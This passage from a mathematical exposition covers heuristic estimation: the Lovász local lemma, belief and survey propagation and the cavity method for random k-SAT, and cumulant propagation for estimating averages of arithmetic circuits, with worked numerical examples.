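Huang and Li (2026), in *The lower tail of triangle counts in sparse random graphs*, determine the typical structure of a graph with unusually few triangles, but not none, in the same range of p. If the number of triangles is above about 0.92 per cent of its mean, the graph typically looks like an ordinary random graph with fewer edges. Below that threshold, it typically consists of two equal halves with few edges inside each. The number of edges jumps at the threshold, from about 21 per cent of the usual number just above it to about 43 per cent just below.

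When the dependence is weak, overlaps can be used to improve the estimate as well as bound its error. *On the probability of nonexistence in binomial subsets* (Mousset, Noever and colleagues, 2017) adds corrections for connected groups of two, three or more triangles. These corrections use joint cumulants, which generalise covariance to larger groups. Under suitable conditions, the remaining error depends on the groups one size larger than those included. The paper also quotes a formula by Dudley Stark and Nicholas Wormald with six such terms. For n = 100 and p = 0.02, the formula gives 0.295, although its accuracy is guaranteed only as n tends to infinity.

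Janson's inequality bounds the probability of unusually few triangles, but no similar bound holds for unusually many. One clique on a small fraction of the vertices can give a graph twice the expected number of triangles, and this is much more likely than a similar bound would allow.

### The Lovász local lemma

Harris's inequality applies to triangles because the presence of each triangle is an increasing event, but many collections of events have both positive and negative correlations. A standard example is the failure of clauses in a logical formula. Each variable is true or false, and a clause of seven literals is an OR of seven different variables, any of which may be negated. A clause fails for one of the 128 settings of its variables, so it fails with probability 1/128 when the values are random. The formula is satisfied if no clause fails.

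Suppose two clauses share one variable. Independence would imply that both fail with probability 2⁻¹⁴. The true probability is 2⁻¹³ if the variable has the same sign in both clauses, and zero if only one clause negates it. These errors can accumulate. For example, there are 128 clauses on the same seven variables, one for each choice of signs. Under independence, the probability of satisfying all of them would be (127/128)¹²⁸, or 37 per cent, but every setting of the variables makes one clause fail, so the true probability is zero.

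The Lovász local lemma excludes such cases by limiting how many events each event can be related to. Suppose that every event has probability at most p and is independent of all the others, taken together, except for at most d of them. If

e·p·(d + 1) ≤ 1,

where e ≈ 2.718, then there is a positive probability that no event occurs. The total number of events does not matter. For clauses of seven literals, d + 1 can be at most 128/e = 47.09, so each clause may share variables with up to 46 others. Every formula that meets this condition has a solution, whereas the satisfiability thresholds that physicists and computer scientists study concern typical random formulas. The University of Washington's *Lovasz Local Lemma* notes that the constant e is asymptotically the best possible.

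The proof shows that a clause fails with probability at most x = 1/(d + 1), given that any set of other clauses hold. It uses induction on the size of that set. We split the set into neighbours, which share a variable with the clause, and the rest. Knowing that the rest hold leaves the probability of failure at p. Requiring the neighbours to hold as well can raise it by at most a factor of one over the probability that they all hold, given the rest. By induction, each neighbour holds with probability at least 1 − x given the others, so the clause fails with probability at most p/(1 − x)^d. The condition on p and d ensures that this is no more than x.

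Applying the claim to N clauses in turn gives a probability of at least (1 − x)^N that they all hold. For 1,000 clauses with d = 46 and x = 1/47, this bound is about 2⁻³¹, while the independence guess is (127/128)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹¹. The proof works for any x with p ≤ x(1 − x)^d, and x = 0.0182 raises the bound to about 2⁻²⁶·⁵. The bound is still much lower than the guess because it must hold for the worst arrangement of shared variables and signs. The lemma gives no upper bound, so it does not show that the guess is accurate.

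### Finding the solution

A success probability of at least 2⁻³¹ proves that a solution exists, but at that rate random guessing would take about two billion attempts to find one. Before József Beck's work in 1991, the known proofs gave no efficient way to find a solution. Beck's algorithm required each clause of k literals to have at most about 2^(k/48) neighbours, and later researchers gradually raised the limit. *A constructive proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Moser, 2008) gave a different kind of proof, and *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma* (Moser and Tardos, 2009) extended the approach to almost every known application.

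Their algorithm starts by giving every variable a random value. As long as some clause fails, it picks any failing clause and draws new random values for only that clause's seven variables. A redraw can make neighbouring clauses fail, so it is not obvious that the process ends.

Moser and Tardos bound the expected number of redraws by tracing each one back to earlier ones. For each redraw they build a tree with the redrawn clause at the root and earlier redraws of the same or neighbouring clauses as its branches. A tree can arise only if every clause in it failed on separate random values, so a tree of n clauses has probability at most pⁿ. Adding these probabilities over all possible trees gives a bound of x/(1 − x) on the expected number of redraws for each clause. With x = 1/47 this is 1/46, so 1,000 clauses need at most about 22 redraws on average. Drawing all the variables afresh each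 time would take about 2,500 attempts, even if the independence guess of 2⁻¹¹ were correct.

*New Constructive Aspects of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Haeupler, 2010) shows that the algorithm's output approximates a random choice among all the solutions, so the algorithm is also useful for studying typical solutions.

### Dependency graphs and unproven independence

Janson's inequality and the local lemma both use a dependency graph, which has a node for each event and a line between any two events that may be related. Each event must be independent of all the events it has no line to, taken together. The local lemma allows any relation between events joined by a line and limits only how many lines each event has, while the bound in Janson's inequality depends on how often joined events occur together.

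Listing the correlated pairs is therefore not enough in general. *Lovász Local Lemma*, also from Zhao's notes, gives an example that amounts to flipping three fair coins, A, B and C. The three events are that A matches B, that B matches C, and that A matches C. Any two of these events are independent, so there are no correlated pairs to list. Assuming all three are independent gives a probability of 1/8 that no coins match. But two of the three coins must match, so the true probability is zero.

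One safe way to build the graph is to draw a line between any two events that depend on a common random variable. Oveis Gharan (2026) explains in *Algorithmic Lovász Local Lemma* that the events not joined to a given event then depend only on other variables, which carry no information about that event. Riordan and Warnke prove that, for increasing events, checking pairs for independence is enough.

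These theorems require a real probability space, meaning a random experiment that gives each event a definite probability, and a proof that everything off the list is independent. A heuristic estimator usually has neither. Whether SHA-256 ever outputs all zeros, for instance, is a fixed fact rather than the outcome of a random experiment.

Choosing the input to SHA-256 at random gives a probability space, but that isn't enough to apply the local lemma. All 256 output bits depend on the same input bits, so the safe choice is to connect every pair in the dependency graph. With p = 1/2 and d = 255, the lemma's e·p·(d + 1) is then about 348, when it must be at most 1. Removing connections would require a proof that the output bits are independent, which the 63 per cent estimate for an all-zero output already assumes. For twin primes, the Chinese remainder theorem proves part of the independence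 needed, but it does not cover all the relevant primes.

Christiano and colleagues note that a proof has to rule out every correlation beyond those already noticed. An estimator can use the same kind of list of dependencies as these theorems, but it presumes independence for everything not on the list and has no bound on the resulting error.

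## Belief propagation and the cavity method on random instances

Physicists have long used estimators of this kind, without error bounds, on random logical formulas. A random 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause is an OR of three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability 1/2. The hardest formulas to solve have about 4.27 clauses per variable, so a typical clause shares variables with about 38 others. The Lovász local lemma applies to three-literal clauses only if each shares variables with at most one other. Belief propagation and the cavity method give estimates for these formulas by presuming independence at one step.

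### Messages on a factor graph

*On the concentration of the number of solutions* (2010) points out that counting a formula's solutions exactly is intractable in general, even with two literals per clause. The crudest heuristic estimate comes from presuming that the clauses are independent. A random assignment satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so the estimate for a formula with n variables and m such clauses is 2ⁿ(7/8)^m.

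Belief propagation also takes account of which clauses share variables. It uses a factor graph, which has a node for each variable, a node for each clause, and a line from each clause to every variable in it. Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina, in *Survey propagation*, define two numbers, or messages, for each line:

- γ(j→a) is the probability that variable j has the value that fails to satisfy clause a, in a random solution of the formula without a.
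- δ(a→i) is the probability that every variable in a except i has the value that fails to satisfy a.

The first equation multiplies probabilities as if the variables were independent:

δ(a→i) = ∏ γ(j→a), over the variables j in a other than i.

The second weighs the two values of j against each other:

γ(j→a) = W(bad) / (W(bad) + W(good)).

"Bad" is the value of j that fails to satisfy a, and "good" is the other value. W(v) is the product of 1 − δ(b→j) over the clauses b other than a that j fails to satisfy when its value is v. The algorithm starts from arbitrary messages and repeats both updates until the messages stop changing. It then computes the probability that j is true from the same weights, with all of j's clauses included.

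If the factor graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, the result is exact. Removing a clause from a tree leaves the clause's variables in separate pieces, so they are independent. For example, in the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃), x₁ can have either value without the first clause, so its γ is 1/2 and the clause's message to x₂ is δ = 1/2. The second clause sends the same message. The weight of x₂ being false is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the weight of it being true is 1, so x₂ is true with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. This matches a direct count, since x₂ is true in four of the formula's five solutions.

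The messages also give the number of solutions. On a tree, the probability of a full assignment is the product of the joint probabilities for each clause's variables, divided by each variable's own probability once for every clause after the first that contains it. For the assignment with all three variables true, this is (2/5 × 2/5)/(4/5) = 1/5. All solutions are equally likely, so each has probability 1/5 and there are five of them.

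### The error from a loop

Adding the clause (x₁ OR x₃) creates a loop through all three variables. The new clause excludes solutions in which x₁ and x₃ are both false. Each is false in two of the five solutions, so if they were independent, both would be false in 4/25 of the solutions and 4.2 solutions would remain. In fact both are false in 1/5 of the solutions, and four remain. The two variables are correlated because if x₁ is false then x₂ must be true, which leaves x₃ free to be false.

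Belief propagation presumes independence at all three clauses at once. By symmetry, every message has the same value γ, which satisfies γ = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), so γ ≈ 0.382. This gives each variable a probability of 0.724 of being true, compared with the correct value of 0.75, and an estimate of 4.24 solutions.

| Constraints | Solutions | Estimate from independent constraints | Belief propagation |
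|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: x₁ OR x₂, x₂ OR x₃ | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ring of three, OR between neighbours | 4 | 3.38 | 4.24 |
| Ring of ten, OR between neighbours | 123 | 57.7 | 122.99 |
| Ring of ten, neighbours must differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the longer OR ring, the error almost vanishes because the correlation between two variables fades with distance. This is encouraging for random 3-SAT, where loops typically appear only at distances of order log n, according to *Message passing in random satisfiability problems*.

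But correlations do not always fade with distance. If neighbours in the ring must differ, one variable's value determines all the others. Setting every message to 1/2 satisfies the equations, but the resulting count is half the true one.

### Why the average number of solutions misleads

The expression 2ⁿ(7/8)^m is also the exact average number of solutions over random formulas with n variables and m clauses. It falls below 1 when m/n exceeds ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The probability that a formula has any solution is at most the average number of solutions, so large formulas above this ratio almost never have one.

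Solutions actually disappear at a lower density. Braunstein and colleagues cite a proof that this density is at most 4.506. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 4,600 clauses has about 2 × 10³⁴ solutions on average, yet almost every large formula of that density has none.

The average is so high because it weights each formula by its number of solutions. One can generate formulas with these weights by choosing a random assignment and then drawing only clauses that it satisfies. Seven of the eight sign patterns for a clause are then possible, and 12 of their 21 literals are true. So 4/7 of the literals agree with the chosen assignment, compared with half in an ordinary random formula.

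This makes many variables lopsided, meaning that they appear far more often with one sign than the other, which makes their clauses easier to satisfy. At 4.6 clauses per variable, the squared difference between a variable's plain and negated appearances averages 17.7 in the weighted formulas, versus 13.8 in ordinary ones. A large random formula is extremely unlikely to be this lopsided, but the few that are have enough solutions to dominate the average. A single 4-clique distorted the average number of copies of the five-vertex shape in the same way.

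The cavity method estimates the average logarithm of the number of solutions, which such rare formulas barely affect. It removes one clause, leaving a "cavity", and presumes that the clause's variables are independent in the remaining formula. Putting the clause back multiplies the number of solutions by 1 − ∏ γ(j→a), just as the third clause above multiplied 5 by 21/25. In a random formula γ varies from line to line, so the method solves for a probability distribution of γ that the message equations leave unchanged.

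### Clusters and replica symmetry breaking

Braunstein and colleagues state two conditions for presuming that a clause's variables are independent once the clause is removed. The variables must be far apart in the remaining graph, and the solutions must form a single phase. Random formulas generally meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on their density. In the physicists' picture, the solutions of a low-density formula form one giant cluster, in which a series of small changes leads from any solution to any other. At higher densities, the solutions break up into many clusters that are far apart. Distant variables can then be correlated because their values depend on which cluster the solution is in, like the variables in the ring where neighbours must differ.

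*Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) explains how physicists test whether distant variables in a formula are nearly independent. They compare two solutions, called replicas, drawn independently at random from all solutions of the formula. If the share of variables on which the replicas agree is almost always the same, the formula is replica symmetric, and distant variables are nearly independent. If a few clusters contain most of the solutions, two replicas agree on more variables when they come from the same cluster, so the share has two typical values. Physicists call this one-step replica symmetry breaking.

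The number of clusters of each size determines whether a few dominate. Suppose the expected number of clusters with about e^(ns) solutions is e^(nΣ), where Σ depends on s. Together they contribute e^(n(s+Σ)) to the average number of solutions. If Σ is negative, a random formula usually has no such clusters. With n = 1,000, s = 0.10 and Σ = −0.02, they would contribute e⁸⁰ to the average, but at most about one formula in 500 million would contain one. Above the "condensation" density, the sizes that contribute most to the average have negative Σ. Most solutions of a typical formula then lie in a few of its largest clusters, and the presumption of independence fails.

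The correction is an instance of Tao's advanced heuristic. It treats distant variables as independent given the cluster, then applies the cavity method to the clusters to estimate their number. The predicted satisfiability threshold is the density at which Σ becomes negative for every size, about 4.267 for 3-SAT. *The random K-satisfiability problem* lists earlier estimates of about 4.48 and 4.40 from other replica calculations. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina extended the calculation to longer clauses in *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method*.

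### Survey propagation

Survey propagation applies this correction to a single formula. Within a cluster, clause a sends a "warning" to variable i if the other variables in a are all fixed at values that fail to satisfy a, so i must satisfy it. The message η(a→i), called a survey, estimates the fraction of clusters in which a sends i a warning.

For each other variable j in the clause, let π₊ be the probability that j receives no warning to take the value that satisfies a, and π₋ the probability that it receives no warning to take the opposite value. If the warnings are independent, then

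η(a→i) = ∏ π₊(1 − π₋) / (π₊ + π₋ − π₊π₋).

The numerator is the probability that j has a warning against satisfying a and none in favour. The denominator is the probability that j's warnings do not contradict each other, because contradictory warnings cannot occur in a cluster of solutions. For example, if π₊ and π₋ are both 1/2 for each of the two other variables in a three-literal clause, each factor is 1/3 and the survey is 1/9. Mertens and colleagues show that the equations are exact when the incoming warnings are independent, as they are on a tree.

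To find a solution, Braunstein and colleagues run the updates until they converge, fix the variables with the strongest bias towards one value, simplify the formula and repeat. Once all the surveys are zero, they run an ordinary local search on the remaining formula. They tested this on 50 random formulas with 100,000 variables and 4.24 clauses per variable. The algorithm solved 22 per cent of the formulas when they fixed 4 per cent of the remaining variables at a time, and all 50 when they fixed 0.125 per cent. With more clauses per variable it often failed, and a failure did not show whether the formula had a solution.

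### One formula or an average over formulas

Both kinds of message passing take a particular formula as input, whereas the average number of solutions and the cavity threshold depend only on the distribution of random formulas.

| Method | Input | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of solutions | n and m | The mean over all random formulas, which becomes less than 1 at a density of 5.19 |
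| Cavity method | Density m/n | The typical number of solutions or clusters, and a threshold of about 4.267 for 3-SAT |
| Belief propagation | One formula | Its number of solutions, and how often each variable is true |
| Survey propagation | One formula | Its number of clusters, and how often each variable is fixed at a given value |

Even an exactly correct threshold can give the wrong answer for a particular formula. For instance, a formula with a very low density has no solution if it includes all eight clauses on the same three variables. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as taking a specific quantity, so the two message-passing algorithms, which run on a particular formula, come closer to the definition than a threshold does. They do not fully meet it, because an estimator must always return a number and their messages may never converge.

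### How failure shows

A ring of three variables in which neighbours must differ has no solution. Unless every message starts at 1/2, the messages never converge, which is a visible warning. If they all start at 1/2, they stay there and give an estimate of one solution, with no sign of the error. Setting one variable, say x₁, to true and running the algorithm again exposes the error, because x₂ and x₃ must then both be false but must also differ from each other. In the ring of ten, messages that alternate between p and 1 − p are stable for any p, so different starting points can lead to different answers.

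When Braunstein and colleagues ran survey propagation on formulas with about 1,000 variables, they often found some on which the messages did not converge. Below 4.3 clauses per variable, convergence was more likely for larger formulas.

Belief propagation can converge to a wrong answer. *Belief Propagation on the random k-SAT model* (2020) examines a softened count, in which a violated clause lowers an assignment's weight without excluding it. For clauses of k literals, with k large, the paper proves that replica symmetry breaks about 0.19 clauses per variable below the satisfiability threshold. Above that point, if the penalty for violations is high enough, belief propagation overestimates the softened count by a factor that grows exponentially with n.

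Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the one-step correction is consistent with its own assumption that certain correlations are absent. For 3-SAT, it is consistent between about 4.15 and 4.267 clauses per variable. They take this as support for the predicted threshold, but it does not prove the assumption.

### What mathematicians have proved

In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that random formulas change abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. His theorem left open whether the density at which this happens converges as n grows. Ding and colleagues proved that it does for every k above some unspecified constant, and that the limit is exactly the value predicted by one-step replica symmetry breaking. Their proof uses a refined second moment method.

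*The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) records that, for large k, the predicted threshold is close to 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2. This is about half a clause per variable below the density at which the average number of solutions reaches 1. At k = 10, the two figures are about 708.9 and 709.4. In relative terms, the average is much more misleading for 3-SAT, where they are 4.267 and 5.19.

Until 2026, no one had proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k ≥ 3. Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, first showed that the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens within a range of order n/log n clauses. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, reports that Carenini then proved the full conjecture, and that OpenAI published another proof by its internal model shortly afterwards.

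OpenAI's proof compares a random formula with two separate smaller ones that have the same density and together have the same number of variables. The large formula is at least as likely to have a solution as the two smaller ones are to both have one. The threshold for large formulas therefore cannot be much lower than for small ones, and since it is at most 2^k, it must approach a limit. The argument does not determine the limit, so 4.267 is still a prediction for 3-SAT. For even k, Mertens and colleagues cite a proof that the true threshold is no higher than the cavity value.

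One simulation study, *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (Lundow, 2017), estimates that the threshold is at most 4.262, only about 0.005 below the cavity prediction. The estimate depends on an unproven assumption of monotonicity.

Gamarnik notes that replica symmetry breaking still has no rigorous justification as a general method, although proofs have confirmed many of the values it predicts. Knowing that solutions exist also does not give an efficient way to find them. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) points out that the proof of the satisfiability threshold for large k gives no polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions at every density below the threshold.

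## Tracking correlations with cumulants and diagrams

Belief propagation goes wrong when a loop correlates variables that it treats as independent. An estimator can instead store correlations as numbers and update them at each step of a computation. Storing the covariance of every pair of variables is not enough, as the earlier example of coins A, B and C shows. Let X be +1 if A matches B and −1 if not, and define Y likewise for B and C, and Z for A and C. Then X and Y are independent fair signs, and Z = XY. Every pair is uncorrelated, but XYZ = X²Y² is always 1, while the product of three independent fair signs would average 0. Joint cumulants extend covariance to groups of any size, so they can record this kind of dependence.

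### Moments and cumulants

A moment is the average of a product, such as E[XYZ]. A partition of a set of variables divides it into separate blocks. The joint cumulants, written κ, are the numbers that make every moment a sum over partitions:

E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = Σ ∏ κ(block),

where the sum runs over all partitions of the variables and the product over the blocks of each partition. Three variables have five partitions, so

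E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

The cumulant of all n variables appears in only one term, and the other terms involve smaller groups. We can therefore solve for the cumulants one order at a time:

- κ(X) = E[X], the mean.
- κ(X,Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance.
- κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[XY]E[Z] − E[XZ]E[Y] − E[YZ]E[X] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z].
- κ(W,X,Y,Z) = E[WXYZ] − E[WX]E[YZ] − E[WY]E[XZ] − E[WZ]E[XY], if all four means are zero. Otherwise there are 15 terms, one for each partition.

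The general inverse formula is also a sum over partitions. The term for a partition with b blocks is the product of the blocks' moments, multiplied by (−1)^(b−1)(b−1)!. *Zeros and critical points of Gaussian fields* (2025) derives these coefficients from Möbius inversion, a general method for undoing sums of this kind.

For the signs X, Y and Z, all the means and covariances are zero, so the third cumulant is E[XYZ] = 1. A variable may appear more than once in a cumulant. For example, κ(X,X) is the variance of X, and κ₄(X) means κ(X,X,X,X).

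Much of the usefulness of cumulants comes from three properties. They are multilinear, which means that

κ(aX + bX′, Y, Z) = aκ(X,Y,Z) + bκ(X′,Y,Z),

and the same holds for every position and every order. This follows from the inverse formula, because each of its terms contains each variable exactly once, inside a single average.

A cumulant is also zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. *Mod-phi convergence I* (2013) calls the link with independence the most important property of cumulants. The proof uses an equivalent definition. Let

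K(t₁, …, tₙ) = log E[exp(t₁X₁ + … + tₙXₙ)],

assuming that this average exists for small t. Differentiating K once with respect to each t, and then setting every t to 0, gives κ(X₁,…,Xₙ). If the variables form two independent groups, the average is a product of two factors, and the logarithm turns it into a sum of two terms. Each term lacks the t's of the other group, so differentiating with respect to all of them gives zero.

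For jointly Gaussian variables, the cumulant generating function K is the quadratic Σ tᵢE[Xᵢ] + ½ Σ tᵢtⱼCov(Xᵢ,Xⱼ). Its third and higher derivatives are zero, so all cumulants above order two are zero.

### Zero as the default

Setting κ(X,Y) to zero gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues propose the same default for larger groups. They say that n variables have "no n-way interactions" if the joint cumulant of all n is zero, and they presume this until someone points out an interaction. For three variables the guess becomes

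E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X,Y)E[Z] + Cov(X,Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y,Z)E[X].

The guess uses any covariances already known. It is exact if one variable is independent of the other two, or if all three are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian also has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same means and covariances, so assuming one adds as little as possible to what is known.

The default estimate of the probability that all three signs are −1 is 1/8. The exact probability is E[(1 − X)(1 − Y)(1 − Z)]/8, which equals (1 − κ(X,Y,Z))/8 because the means and covariances are zero. When the estimator is given the argument that Z = XY, its estimate of the third cumulant rises from 0 to 1 and its estimate of the probability falls to 0, which is correct.

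Christiano and colleagues think that guessing zero for an unknown cumulant is better than making no guess, though they do not claim that zero is right. They also think it is not obvious how to improve on that guess.

### Wick's theorem and diagrams

For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, only partitions into pairs contribute to a moment. E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] is therefore the sum, over all ways of pairing up the variables, of the product of the pairs' covariances. This is Wick's theorem, known in statistics as Isserlis's theorem. If we number the four copies of X in E[X⁴], the pairings are 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. If X has variance σ², each pairing contributes σ² × σ², so E[X⁴] = 3σ⁴. With six copies, the first has five possible partners and the next unpaired copy has three, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 pairings and E[X⁶] = 15σ⁶.

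Diagrams help to organise these sums when the factors are themselves products. We draw a dot for each variable, a circle around the dots that belong to the same product, and a line between the dots of each pair. E[X²Y²] has two circles of two dots. One pairing joins the dots inside each circle and contributes E[X²]E[Y²]. The other two join the circles, and each contributes Cov(X,Y)². Subtracting E[X²]E[Y²] leaves

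Cov(X²,Y²) = 2Cov(X,Y)²,

which is the sum over the connected diagrams alone.

In general, the joint cumulant of several products is the sum over all connected diagrams. For non-Gaussian variables, a block may contain any number of dots and contributes its cumulant. *Robust Nearly-Efficient Estimation of Large Panels with Factor Structures* (2019) credits the formula to Malyshev (1980). Any diagram divides the circles into connected groups, so the sum over all diagrams is a sum over partitions of the circles, in which each group contributes the sum of its connected diagrams. The partition formula for the moment of the products has the same form and determines the cumulants uniquely, so the connected sums must be the cumulants.

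Let z be a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x = z². The 15 pairings for E[z⁶] = E[x³] divide as follows.

| Pairings of three circles, each with two dots | Number | Term in E[x³] |
|---|---|---|
| No circles joined | 1 | κ(x)³ |
| Two circles joined, one separate | 6 | 3κ(x)κ(x,x) |
| All three circles joined | 8 | κ(x,x,x) |

So x has mean 1, variance 2 and third cumulant 8.

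### Hermite polynomials

These diagrams apply to polynomials, but many computations use other functions, such as a threshold. Hermite polynomials extend the method to these functions. The first four are He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z. In a diagram, He_k is a circle of k dots with no lines between them. For example, the −1 in z² − 1 cancels the pairing of the two dots with each other.

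Let X and Y be standard Gaussians with covariance ρ. Every dot in the circle for He_j(X) must pair with a dot in the circle for He_k(Y). This is possible only if j = k, in which case there are k! ways to do it. So E[He_j(X)He_k(Y)] is k!ρ^k if j = k, and zero otherwise.

A function f with E[f(z)²] finite has the expansion f(z) = Σ c_k He_k(z)/k!, where c_k = E[f(z)He_k(z)]. The covariance follows term by term:

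Cov(f(X), f(Y)) = Σ c_k²ρ^k/k!, for k from 1 upwards.

For f(z) = z², the only non-zero coefficients are c₀ = 1 and c₂ = 2, and the sum is 2ρ², as the diagrams gave. If f is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise, then c₀ = 1/2, c₁ = 1/√(2π), c₂ = 0 and c₃ = −1/√(2π), so the probability that X and Y are both positive is

1/4 + ρ/(2π) + ρ³/(12π) + …

At ρ = 0.5 the exact probability is 1/3. Assuming independence gives 0.25, the term in ρ raises this to 0.3296, and the term in ρ³ raises it to 0.3329.

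Wu and colleagues extend this to variables that are not Gaussian, for use on neural networks. They calculate each coefficient as if the variable were Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The coefficients then account for every block of one or two dots inside a single circle. These blocks would otherwise produce infinitely many diagrams of similar size. Each remaining block either links different circles or contains at least three dots.

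### Cumulant propagation

An arithmetic circuit is like a Boolean circuit, but its nodes are real numbers, some of which may be constants, and its gates add or multiply two earlier nodes. Christiano and colleagues estimate the average output of such circuits when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

The paper's simplest method, mean propagation, adds the means at a sum gate and multiplies them at a product gate. It is exact for sums, but it estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true value is 1. Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of every pair of nodes, and adds Cov(x,y) to the estimated mean of a product xy. In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have covariance 1 because they share z₂, so the estimate changes from 0 to the correct value, 1.

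The covariance of a product with another node w depends on the third cumulant of x, y and w. Covariance propagation treats the three as jointly Gaussian, which gives

Cov(xy, w) = E[x]Cov(y,w) + E[y]Cov(x,w),

and it uses a similar rule for the variance of a product.

Suppose a circuit computes z⁶ by the steps x = z × z, y = x × x and output = x × y. Covariance propagation correctly gives x a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and y a mean of 3. But it then estimates Cov(x,y) as 2 + 2 = 4, and so the average output as 1 × 3 + 4 = 7. The true average is 15. The missing 8 is the third cumulant of x, which comes from the eight pairings that join all three circles.

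Cumulant propagation keeps track of such terms. Each input starts with a variance of 1, and its other cumulants are zero. If R is any list of other nodes, the rules are

κ(x + y, R) = κ(x, R) + κ(y, R)

κ(xy, R) = κ(x, y, R) + Σ κ(x, A)κ(y, B),

where the sum runs over all ways to split R into two lists A and B, either of which may be empty. The rule for sums is multilinearity. The rule for products lists the connected diagrams: the circle for xy has two dots and every other circle has one, so each block must contain x or y. In the printed pseudocode, the last factor has x where it should have y. For the z⁶ circuit, the rule gives Cov(x,y) = κ(x,x,x) + 2κ(x)κ(x,x) = 8 + 4 = 12, and the estimate becomes 3 + 12 = 15.

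The product rule expresses a cumulant of n nodes in terms of one with n + 1, so the calculation has to stop somewhere. An argument π determines where by listing the groups of nodes whose cumulants the program should track. The program sets all other cumulants to zero. To combine several arguments, it merges their lists.

For example, suppose the advice for the circuit that computes z⁴ = x × x includes all the means, the variance of z and the pair (x, x). The product rule reduces κ(x, x) to κ(x, z, z). The advice doesn't include the triple (x, z, z), so the program sets κ(x, z, z) to zero and estimates the average of z⁴ as 1. If the advice also includes that triple, the program computes κ(x, z, z) = 2 and gets the correct average of 3.

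Full covariance propagation on a circuit with n gates takes about n² steps. If advice selects which covariances to track, the number of steps is about the number of gates plus the number of selected covariances. The saving is larger at higher orders, where Christiano and colleagues say it can be the difference between exponential and polynomial time. They found that tracking higher cumulants kept improving their estimates, but did not publish these experiments. They also warn that it is easy to construct circuits for which covariance propagation is worse than no estimate at all.

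### Negative squares and negative probabilities

Christiano and colleagues consider cumulant propagation inadequate because it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. This violates one of their coherence conditions, that an estimator should respect proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that Cov(X,Y) = Cov(Y,Z) = 0.9, but the advice omits the pair (X, Z). Then

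E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2Cov(X,Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X,Z).

Setting the missing covariance, Cov(X,Z), to zero gives an impossible answer, −1.2, because X and Z are both so closely correlated with Y that Cov(X,Z) must be at least 0.62. The highest-entropy distribution with the known covariances has Cov(X,Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a possible answer, 0.42.

Probabilities can come out negative even when the estimator knows every covariance. Suppose that exactly one of three events occurs, each with probability 1/3, and let A, B and C be 1 if the corresponding event occurs and 0 if not. No two can occur together, so each covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. If the third cumulant is zero, the estimated probability that all three occur is

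E[ABC] = 1/27 + 3 × (1/3) × (−1/9) = −2/27.

The true probability is 0, and the true third cumulant is 2/27. Presuming full independence gives 1/27, which is closer to the truth, so using the covariances makes the estimate worse in this case. The estimate that uses them is also another negative estimate for a square, because ABC is always 0 or 1 and so equals its own square.

A Gaussian distribution with these means and covariances exists, and its average of ABC is −2/27. The estimate is impossible only because A, B and C are always 0 or 1. Tracking cumulants above order two introduces another problem. In 1939 Józef Marcinkiewicz proved that no distribution has a K(t) that is a polynomial of degree 3 or higher (as stated in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, 2026). A variable with any non-zero cumulant above order two therefore has infinitely many non-zero cumulants. If an estimator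 tracks a non-zero third cumulant and sets all cumulants above some order to zero, no random variable has the resulting list of cumulants.

The case of degree 3 shows why. The size of an average is at most the average size, so for any complex number t,

|E[exp(tX)]| ≤ E[exp(Re(t)X)],

where Re(t) is the real part of t. Suppose that K(t) is a cubic with third cumulant κ₃ > 0, and take t of length r at an angle of 120 degrees. Then t³ = r³ and Re(t) = −r/2. For large r, the left side grows roughly like exp(κ₃r³/6), while the right side shrinks roughly like exp(−κ₃r³/48), which contradicts the inequality. If κ₃ is negative, the same argument applies to −X.

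Truncation can still give correct answers, as it did for z⁶, because a calculation may need only a few cumulants. The theorem does not limit how many zeros can come between two non-zero cumulants, but *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) proves such a limit for bounded variables. The problem also affects the Edgeworth series, which corrects a Gaussian approximation with higher cumulants. According to *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions*, the truncated series violates the requirement that probabilities be non-negative.

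Christiano and colleagues give an example with a single variable that has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. Setting the untracked sixth cumulant to zero gives E[X⁴] = 3 + 100 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515, so

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

The paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴]. E[X⁶] must be at least E[X⁴]²/E[X²] = 10,609, so the sixth cumulant must be at least 9,094.

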